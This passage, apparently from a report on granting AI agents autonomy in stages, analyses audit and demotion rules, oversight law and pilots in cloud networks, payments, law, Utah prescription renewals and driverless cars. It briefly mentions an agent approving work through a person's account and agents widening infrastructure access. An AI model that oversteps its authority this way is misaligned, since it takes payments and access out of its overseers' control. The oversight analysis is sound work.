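| Demotion for errors | A third failure among the latest 200 audited refunds |
| Updates | After a new model, instructions or tools, approval returns until the new version replays 300 recently settled refunds with at most one failure |
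| Expiry | 90 days, renewable if the 900 audits in that time found at most seven failures |

One failure found in 300, with an 80% catch rate, gives an upper bound of just under 2% on the agent's failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about one attempt in twenty, one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only two in three, and one with a rate of around 0.2% would pass nine in ten. The rule will therefore hold back some good agents, which is reasonable when holding them back means three minutes of review.

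Repeated attempts weaken the rule. With five tries, the 2% agent would have about a 22% chance of passing, so the shop allows two attempts a quarter and starts a new set of 300 each time. A demoted agent also needs a new set and a new authorization.

If the agent's failure rate later rose to 5%, the audits would find the third failure after about a week on average. By then, the agent would have made about 11 wrong refunds, worth roughly $700. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, the agent would rarely be demoted by chance.

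After a demotion, people review all 30 daily refunds again, which takes 90 minutes instead of the 30 needed for audits. The shop has to keep someone trained and available for the extra hour. Otherwise, its staff will approve the backlog without reading it when the agent is most likely to be wrong.

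## Checking whether the method will work in another field

Refunds suit the shop's promotion rule because each one is small, a clerk can check it in three minutes, and customers usually complain within a month if it is wrong. Suppose the shop also wants an agent to negotiate its warehouse leases. The shop signs perhaps two a year, a bad clause might cost nothing until 2031, and the agent would never be promoted under a rule that requires 300 graded cases. Before a company copies the procedure from software, it should check which features of software made the procedure workable and whether it can replace the ones its own field lacks.

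### What software had in place

Software work divides into small units. A pull request may change a single line, so a reviewer can understand it and rejecting it wastes little work. When work comes as one large piece, such as a merger agreement, there are few cases to learn from, and reviewers hesitate to send back weeks of work. A team can approve the piece in parts, but must then check the whole separately. In the SpecBench tests, features built by agents often passed individually but failed when combined.

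A code change has no effect until someone merges it, but a phone call takes effect at once, so a later review can only assess the damage. For many actions, the agent can queue a proposal for other software to carry out after a delay. The delay helps only if it includes a check, or a message to someone who would recognise a mistake such as a wrong payment.

Automated tests take so little effort that a team can run them on every change. In a field without such tests, each check takes an expert's time, and the team ends up with a backlog or careless approvals. A second expert can grade a random sample instead. Programs can still check parts of the work. For example, they can confirm that a court case cited in a letter exists, but not that it supports the argument.

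Many software faults show up within hours, but in fields where mistakes take years to surface, a clean record may only mean that nobody has found them yet. Experts can grade the work now, or the deployer can test the agent on old cases with known outcomes. Unpublished cases are better for this, because a model that saw the outcomes during training will get a misleadingly high score.

Teams can reverse most code changes. In a field where they can't reverse an agent's actions, a staged release would still limit the number of mistakes, but each one would be permanent. Caps and payment in instalments keep the loss small, and insurance can cover part of it, but a payout can't make leaked information secret again.

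Tests on a copy of a program are informative partly because the copy behaves much like the original. Nobody can copy a supplier or a judge, so the usual substitute is a simulator. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, tests the results on emulated equipment. An emulator can reveal a route that leads nowhere, but it can't reveal that a customer depends on an undocumented setting. Good results in a simulator therefore justify starting a shadow run but don't replace it.

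Software companies also had experienced reviewers and years of recorded changes before agents arrived. A field without such records has to create them first. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how a cloud provider did this for network repairs. Software recorded engineers' commands and decisions as they fixed faults, and the provider turned recurring patterns into written procedures and tested them against past incidents. This works only while the experts still do the job, because a company that dismisses them first loses both its reviewers and the source of its records.

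These features can partly make up for one another. The shop can't reverse its refunds, for example, but each one costs only $20. The worst combination is a mistake that nobody can undo and nobody notices for a year.

### Networks and cloud infrastructure

Infrastructure is the field closest to application development because engineers write much of its configuration as code, in text files that specify which servers, networks and permissions to set up. An agent can propose a change to these files in a pull request, as it would for an application. However, once the change goes live, two edited lines can open a database to the internet or cut off a working service. If the change deletes data, restoring the old file doesn't bring it back.

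Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 infrastructure-as-code pull requests from 49,241 GitHub repositories. Agents' pull requests rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. Most came from what the researchers call silent agents, which leave traces in individual commits but not in the pull request's author or description. The median silent-agent pull request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for people, so the units of work are getting larger even in this field.

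An agent's record partly reflects where it has worked. Projects merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. But within the same repository, after adjustment for size, tool and date, they merged silent agents' pull requests 4 percentage points less often than people's. Silent agents' overall rate is higher because they work mostly in repositories that accept more of everyone's changes. Those repositories merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

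Barrak and colleagues also sorted changes by how suitable they are for delegation. Changes to the settings of existing resources look suitable, as do fixes and formatting, though more tentatively. The researchers recommend targeted review when an agent creates, extends, migrates, restructures or removes infrastructure. Agents broadened access in 24.1% of their extensions. About a quarter of migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, but this estimate is uncertain because the test of the labelling model included only three such cases.

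The sorting is a useful start but too coarse to serve as a permission table. Changes to existing settings fall in the "delegate" group even though 10.4% of the agents' changes broadened access and an estimated 7.5% might have destroyed data. A team that stopped reviewing them would let changes that broaden access through unchecked. It is safer to have software inspect each change and hold any that widens access or deletes stored data. Terraform, the tool behind most of these files, can list what a change would destroy before applying it.

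The study measures whether projects accepted the changes, not whether live services failed afterwards. The researchers set their thresholds after seeing the results, and the groups apply only to agents whose role was not disclosed. Where the agent's role was disclosed, the merge rate for its work was 8.4 percentage points lower than for people's work, even for the same type of change in the same repository.

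*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports results from live operation. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes agents that repair faults in a cloud network with over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. The provider spent three months standardising its automatic rules, four introducing AI recommendations, five handing over authority in steps, and six extending the agents from 12 kinds of incident to 47. The agents resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without a person. Repairs took five minutes on average, compared with 10.2 hours for common incidents at the start. The agents caused no incidents in the two most serious grades.

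The results are impressive, but the provider decided which incidents qualified, and it presumably began with the easier ones. The speedup would be smaller if the comparison covered the same incidents before and after. By the rule of three, six months without a serious incident is also compatible with a true rate of up to one every two months. Malik reports elsewhere that under 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and that none of these repairs affected customers.

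Several safeguards depend on features of networks. Before a repair, software saves the device's settings and checks that other devices could carry its traffic if it failed. Another agent then watches for problems and restores the old settings if the repair doesn't work. Spare equipment allows low-risk experiments on the live network, and few other fields have an equivalent. Bilal and colleagues add that network engineers already have tools to check in advance whether a new configuration would break a connection or violate a policy. Changing from one configuration to another safely is harder, since a network can fail partway through the change even if both configurations are valid.

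Even in this favourable setting, the provider spent three months restructuring its alerts, which it had written for people to read, before it could train models on them. Managers were also reluctant to let the system act alone when 94% of its recommendations were correct. They had a reason to be cautious, because at 3,000 incidents a day, a 6% error rate would mean 180 wrong recommendations. Malik, however, attributes such resistance largely to a lack of trust and a fixation on the worst case.

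An older trial shows why the measure of success matters. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), over 100 engineers used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 while building and running a large demonstration network. The chatbot ran 85.1% of its commands without syntax errors. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but a command with correct syntax can still disconnect the wrong customer.

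### Payments and other financial operations

Far fewer detailed results from live use are public for payments and legal work. The assessments of these fields are based on how the work is organised, and a company should test them in its own trial.

Payments have some of software's advantages. Each payment is a separate unit, accounts departments keep good records, and a program can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note. The main weakness is that payments can be hard to reverse, because a recipient can refuse to return the money or may already have spent it.

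Suppose the shop's agent pays 100 supplier invoices a day, averaging $2,000, and gets 1% of them wrong. Without any check, the shop misdirects $2,000 a day. A two-day hold by itself changes almost nothing. If software compares each held invoice with the order and delivery and catches 60% of the errors, the figure falls to $800. If the employees who placed the orders are also notified during the hold, and their objections catch half of the remaining errors, it falls to $400. Suppliers who expect to wait 30 days won't mind a hold, but the method doesn't suit payments that must arrive within seconds.

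Fraud needs a different check, because an attacker may send a message in a supplier's name with new bank details, and the next invoice will still match a real order. Someone should confirm the change by calling a phone number already on file, since any number in the message may belong to the attacker. A good record on small payments is also weak evidence about large ones, because a fraudster has little reason to attack an agent that can pay only $50.

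A shadow run is relatively easy to arrange for payments. For a month, the agent can propose payments while staff make the real ones, and the shop can then compare the two. Loans are harder to check because a borrower may take years to default, and a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Counting defaults therefore misses mistaken refusals, so the lender would also have to ask experts to reassess a random sample of refused applications.

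### Legal work

Contracts and letters have no effect until someone signs or sends them, so there is time to review the drafts. Law firms also have skilled reviewers, but their time is expensive and much of what they check is a matter of judgement. Software can verify dates, quotations and that cited cases exist, but a firm may not learn whether a clause protects the client until a dispute years later, if there ever is one.

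This makes it hard for an agent to earn autonomy through its record. Suppose a faulty supply contract would cost $300,000 and a lawyer's review costs $300. By the earlier formula, n ≈ 3 × H / c, a firm would need 3,000 clean contracts before it could drop the review. At 20 contracts a week, that would take almost three years, and the firm would probably have changed models several times by then. It would also have to rely on other lawyers to grade the contracts, because few would reach a court.

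Some legal mistakes are permanent. A firm can quickly correct a draft, but it may have no remedy for a missed deadline, and it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential document to the other side. At first, it is sensible to let the agent sort documents, check citations and write drafts, while a lawyer decides what to send, file or settle.

| Condition | Networks and cloud | Payments | Legal work |
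|---|---|---|---|
| Small units | Mostly, though agents' changes are large | Yes | Sometimes; long documents need splitting |
| Changes wait | Yes, until someone applies them | Only with a hold | Yes, until someone signs, sends or files |
| Cheap automatic checks | Many | Good for matching orders, poor for fraud | Citations and dates; a second lawyer for the rest |
| Mistakes show soon | Outages, yes; excess access, no | Days to months; years for loans | Often years, so experts must grade the work now |
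| Changes can be undone | Settings, yes; deleted data, only from backups | Often not; caps limit the loss | Drafts, yes; filings and disclosures, often not |
| Realistic tests | Emulators and spare equipment | A shadow run on real invoices | Old cases, which are an imperfect guide |
| Reviewers and records | Yes, though records may need restructuring | Yes | Yes, but costly and confidential |
| Reasonable first task to do alone | Reversible repairs where a spare device exists | Small payments to known accounts that match an order | Sorting documents and checking citations |

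### What carries over

A company that moves the procedure to another field can still rate actions, limit permissions, grade proposals, release in stages and demote agents based on evidence. Malik describes the main ideas of the cloud provider's design as independent of the field, but the examples are computing, storage and application services. These share most of software's advantages, so they are weak support for using the design in a law firm.

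An agent's track record in one field doesn't carry over to another. An agent with 3,000 successful code fixes has no record on supplier invoices, and a mistake there costs a different amount, so neither the old failure rate nor the old loss figure applies. Bilal and colleagues are similarly careful with research, labelling a safeguard tested in another field "transferred evidence" so that nobody mistakes it for one proven on live networks.

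Agents in many fields run on the same models, and a new model that makes fewer mistakes in code often makes fewer elsewhere. A deployer can reasonably use that improvement to decide which tasks to try next. But the gains can be uneven, as Srinivasan and colleagues found when they tested teams of agents on two tasks.

A replay can show whether the improvement carries over to a particular task. Suppose the shop saves 500 settled invoices that no model has seen. The old model gets 40 wrong and the new one 15, so the improvement clearly extends to invoices. But 15 errors in 500 show only that the failure rate is probably below about 4.6%. If the shop can tolerate only 1%, it still has to review the payments. It should also look at the 15 errors individually. If the old model handled eight of those invoices correctly, the update has introduced new faults that the lower total hides.

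The shop could also test whether coding scores predict performance on invoices by running five models on the same 500 cases and comparing their ranking with their ranking on a coding benchmark. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so a perfect match would be good evidence that coding ability predicts which model handles invoices best. The shop would still need the invoice results to know how often that model fails.

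### Liability, authority and consent

An agent can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents' risks, and conclude that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability alone. Each may therefore expect another to pay. Before release, the deployer should settle in writing who compensates the victim of a wrong payment, who has to keep the trace, and whether its insurance covers actions that no employee approved.

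Other fields may restrict who can approve work. In most software projects, the company can let anyone it likes merge a change, but a bank's agreement with its customer may name the people who can release a payment, and a court may accept filings only from a qualified lawyer. In such cases, an agent can prepare the work, but its good record doesn't give the agent the right to approve it. If the agent could use a person's account to approve work, as the one in Manji's study did, it might release payments that nobody had authorised.

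Consent is easiest to get when the person taking the risk also benefits. A developer who lets an agent edit a hobby project has accepted the consequences. A law firm's client can agree to the use of an agent, perhaps in return for a lower fee, but the opposing party hasn't agreed and could face a baseless claim. A random canary release is also harder to justify when the cases are legal disputes rather than page views. Where a deployer can't get consent, it can at least tell those affected that an agent is involved, offer them a decision by a person, and correct mistakes without making them go to court.

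Consent also limits how records can be used. A client who lets a lawyer read a file hasn't necessarily agreed to let the firm reuse it to test every new model.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, and must stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

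The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for autonomy in steps. An exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts certain police, migration, border or asylum uses. For other systems, whether oversight is sufficient depends largely on the meaning of "effectively". A stop button does little once a payment has been sent, and someone who approves every prompt without reading it is probably not overseeing the system effectively.

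Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who would need a manager's permission to stop the agent probably wouldn't qualify.

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to these dates. In its text, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that delays in publishing technical standards and setting up national bodies had made compliance harder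 than expected. By October, only the official standard on quality management had appeared, so companies still have to work out for themselves what effective oversight involves.

The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 14. But they allow the European Commission to limit several requirements, including those in Article 14, for certain regulated products if the safety laws covering those products give at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements.

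Whether the duty applies depends on how the AI is used rather than on the field. For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network. Many network-repair agents would probably fall outside the duty too, unless their failure could endanger people's health or safety.

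Among financial uses, McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary supplier payments. The creditworthiness category has an exception for fraud detection, though a false alarm can still leave someone without access to their money.

For legal work, the Act covers systems that help courts, or bodies that resolve disputes outside court, to interpret facts and apply the law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software that drafts small-claims decisions, even in routine cases. An explanatory recital in the Act, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, says that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A court could therefore let an agent draft thousands of small-claims decisions, but a person would still have to make the final decision in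 each case, even if every earlier draft had been perfect.

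## Medicine: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians prescribe medicine, but in October 2025 it waived some rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Under the plan, doctors would approve every renewal at first, then check renewals after they were issued, then check only a sample. Utah has published the agreement, some early results and its dispute with its medical board, so the case is unusually well documented.

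Prescription renewals have some of the features that made autonomy workable in software. Each renewal is a small, separate decision that a doctor can check before it reaches the pharmacy, and guidelines cover many of these decisions. But a mistake may take months to show, and nobody can undo the effects of a drug that a patient has taken.

### What the AI may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for the 192 medicines on an attached list. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids. All parties signed the agreement, despite the word "draft" in its heading.

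A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

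The 192 medicines in the agreement include vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which controls irregular heartbeats. They all go through the same phases together, even though an unnecessary month of vitamin E rarely matters and a wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. It would have been safer to start with the mildest medicines and require separate evidence for the rest.

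The state also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, so in the later phases a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who has never seen it. Patients can still sue.

### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review | Measures that Doctronic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, doctors' agreement with it, successful transmissions |
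| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and referred cases each quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Press reports describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement does. Fortune (2026), relying on the company, and Medical Economics (2026) both reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. With nine categories on the list, that would mean 2,250 checks before the AI acted alone. The agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention categories, so 250 is the total. The state can amend the plan in writing and may have tightened it since.

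If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the 250 would involve a blood thinner or a related drug. Even if the AI handled all of those correctly, the sample would be so small that its true failure rate for these drugs could still be more than a third.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but not the results it needs to advance. The state later told the medical board that the company must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, but again gave no number. Officials therefore have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, which tends to make the system look better than it is. One of the measures, the share of requests the AI approves, is also ambiguous, because a high share may mean that the patients are suitable or that the AI is approving requests too readily.

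The power to stop is broader, since either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state can also demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations. However, no set number of errors automatically returns the system to an earlier phase. A rule that does this, like the online shop's, would be easy to add.

### The first results

About three months after the January launch, Utah posted an update in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Among the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic had rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

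The update also mentions an outside security test, which found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled substances. This is reassuring about ordinary patients, but not about someone who lies to get a drug. A doctor might notice such a request in phase one, but the later phases remove that check before the medicine goes out, so the company should repeat the security test before each of them.

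Results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal in 180 of 250 cases and refer 70, and doctors would disagree with about 16 of the recommendations.

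The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have judged every case honestly, but their employer needs a high rate of agreement with the AI to reach the next phase. They were also reviewing the AI's recommendations, which are easier to agree with than to reach independently. The state could measure how closely the doctors read by planting faulty recommendations, as a software team can do with its reviewers.

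Agreement rose from 91% to 97% after a second review, and Doctronic uses the higher figure in public. The second reviewers must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Some of those reversals were probably right, since doctors make mistakes too. But the state describes the second review as covering cases of disagreement, so it could correct only mistakes that counted against the AI. A renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved still counted toward the 97%. A fairer second review would include a random sample of the approved cases and hide the AI's and the first doctor's decisions from the reviewers.

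The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, provides a more useful comparison by showing that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Because clinicians sometimes disagreed among themselves, perfect agreement with the AI was never possible, as with the software maintainers in METR's study. According to the slides, the AI was generally too cautious and most disagreements were mild.

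The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and it is right. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient should come in now or in three months, while an AI that agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other may occasionally miss a dangerous drug interaction. An agreement rate counts each as one disagreement. An AI that is too cautious in general may also refer many harmless cases and still approve a harmful one that looks routine.

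### What 250 cases can show

If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, the chance that phase one's 250 cases include no such renewal is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful renewals, the chance of finding none would be 88%.

The table extends this to larger numbers of cases. The third column uses the rule of three, and the last column assumes about 67 completed renewals a month, the most the pilot can have averaged up to September.

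| Renewals without harm | Chance of seeing this if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Highest harm rate still plausible | Time at 67 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 1.2% | 4 months |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 29% | 0.24% | 19 months |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 45 months |

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a national service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would harm 1,000 people. The first two phases can't rule out a rate that high, even if every case goes well. They are still worth having because they can reveal common faults, such as misread labels or a guideline that the AI applies wrongly.

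Phase three would add evidence very slowly. At 67 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample is three to seven cases. If 1% of renewals contained an error, reviewers would find one every 15 to 30 months on average. A fixed minimum, say 50 cases a month, would work better until the service grows.

The absence of reported incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a harm gets reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the renewal. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine is well placed to do this, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews it. The company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. It does send the renewal to Surescripts, so a doctor whose records connect to that network can look it up.

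### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

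The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board was welcome to examine the data and future proposals.

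This is a better response to the request for an immediate stop than to the underlying objection. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, the patient is probably about as safe as with any other remote service. But the board was concerned about renewals without that approval, which the later phases are meant to allow. The state could have compromised by letting phase one continue and giving the board a say in what evidence would justify phase two.

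The board compared the AI with a careful reassessment that patients don't always get. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment also comes to harm. A fair test would compare the AI's patients with similar patients under current care, including those whose renewals arrive late. The agreement doesn't set up such a comparison group, so even a completed pilot may not settle the question.

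Safe renewal depends heavily on what patient information the AI has. Safe use of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, requires blood tests. Under the agreement, the AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may not remember the result or know that it was abnormal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in public materials to show that the system had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They pointed out that the system's rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

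This is the most serious weakness in the design, because the later phases rely on the AI to recognise which cases need a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' existing records and notes how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. The state's slides list better requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot. By July, several drugs had been removed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A simple interim rule would let the AI renew a medicine that needs monitoring only when it can read a recent test result.

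Other critics focused on how the state supervised the pilot. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises the concerns of Michelle Mello, a professor of health law. She noted that the public knew little about the system's performance, that no independent evaluation was planned, and that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence.

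The state has acted on some of this by beginning an independent review, asking for clearer terms on liability and forming an advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello. But in July the board directly overseeing the program still consisted of five AI specialists and no doctors, according to Perrone's Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### Where the pilot stands

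Perrone also reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. That is the last clear public report on the program's phase. The agreement was to run for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement or is counting the 12 months from the January launch.

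The newest figures come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of them, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The 72% from May is much higher, probably because it counts something different. Many requests may end before the AI makes a recommendation, for example because the medicine isn't on the list or the photo is unreadable. Whatever the reason, the pilot has so far saved doctors less work than the 72% implies.

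Ten volunteer clinicians are conducting the independent review. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. Two doctors are less likely than one to object because of personal preference, so these cases deserve more weight than the disagreements in the company's data. The 13 cases don't show that any patient was harmed, particularly if a doctor caught the problem before the renewal went out.

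The published account doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed, so the rate of flagged renewals is uncertain. The clinicians flagged more than 2% if they looked at every completed renewal, or about 0.6% if they looked at all 2,317 requests. At these rates, roughly 6 to 20 of the 1,000 patients in phase two would have a questionable renewal sent to the pharmacy before any doctor saw it. The online shop's limit for $60 refunds was 2%, and a wrong prescription can do far more damage than a wrong refund. On these figures, ending prior review for the whole list would be premature, though the state might reasonably end it for the mildest medicines.

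### Newer pilots and a draft law

Utah has extended the approach to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August alongside Doctronic's. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines, and a doctor has to check its first 250 requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it can't handle antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances, and it must pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These restrictions are better suited to rare dangers than a 250-request trial, which may never include one, but they still depend on patients answering honestly when they are unwell.

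In October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new work includes acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and this time the state announced outside evaluators at the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed contracts with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Hospitals hold patients' records and see the patients again, so they may be able to fill two of the gaps in the Doctronic pilot.

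The acne pilot is a bigger step than more renewals because the AI will propose a patient's first prescription. With a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has usually tolerated the drug, so Doctronic's record can't show how well an AI does without that information. Doctors must still review every acne case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

On 24 November, Utah's AI office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session that would define what counts as review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines a "meaningful review" as one in which a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does checking afterwards,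 confirming only that a form is complete, or letting the output go ahead unless someone objects. A review also doesn't count if the clinician has too many cases, too little time or too little information to judge the specific case.

By this definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot includes meaningful review, and only if its doctors have enough time and information. The draft would allow systems to act before a clinician reviews the case, or without meaningful review, only under a temporary state agreement like Doctronic's. Such an agreement could not waive malpractice liability. The parties that control the system, including its developer, could face malpractice claims as health care providers do, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

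That would give companies a strong financial reason not to stop requiring a doctor's approval too early. It wouldn't determine how many error-free cases are enough, so the agreements would still need to set pass marks for each phase and each group of medicines.

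## Driverless cars: autonomy widened by permit and by area

Remote staff can help a driverless car in a confusing situation, but they don't have time to approve each manoeuvre, such as braking, the way a doctor can check a prescription before the pharmacy fills it. Safety therefore depends on limits to where and when the cars may drive, gradual expansion of those limits, and records of what went wrong.

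California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants driverless cars autonomy in formal steps. Waymo, the main operator there, is owned by Google's parent company and provides over half a million driverless rides a week across its US cities.

### California's permits

California drafted its current rules in 2025 and adopted them on 28 April 2026. The table shows the steps for ordinary cars, from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

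| Step | Who can intervene | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person in the driver's seat | A testing permit |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff only | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and a second permit |
| Deployment | Remote staff only | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, and a year's records of crashes, hard braking and stranded cars |
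| Paid passenger service | Remote staff only | Separate approval from the state's utilities commission |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car and the company's operations are safe enough. It has to provide most of the assurance, because 50,000 miles of driving is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car has an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with three times that crash rate would still have a 57% chance.

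The 2026 rules also made it easier to respond to smaller problems. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars out within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its permit.

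### Widening the service, and narrowing it again

Each permit covers an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself. The company must certify that it designed its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. To widen the domain, it has to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes driverless operation on all road types, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog, but excludes it when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. The main limit is therefore the map. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News. The DMV then approved a much larger area, but Waymo gave no timetable for serving the new parts.

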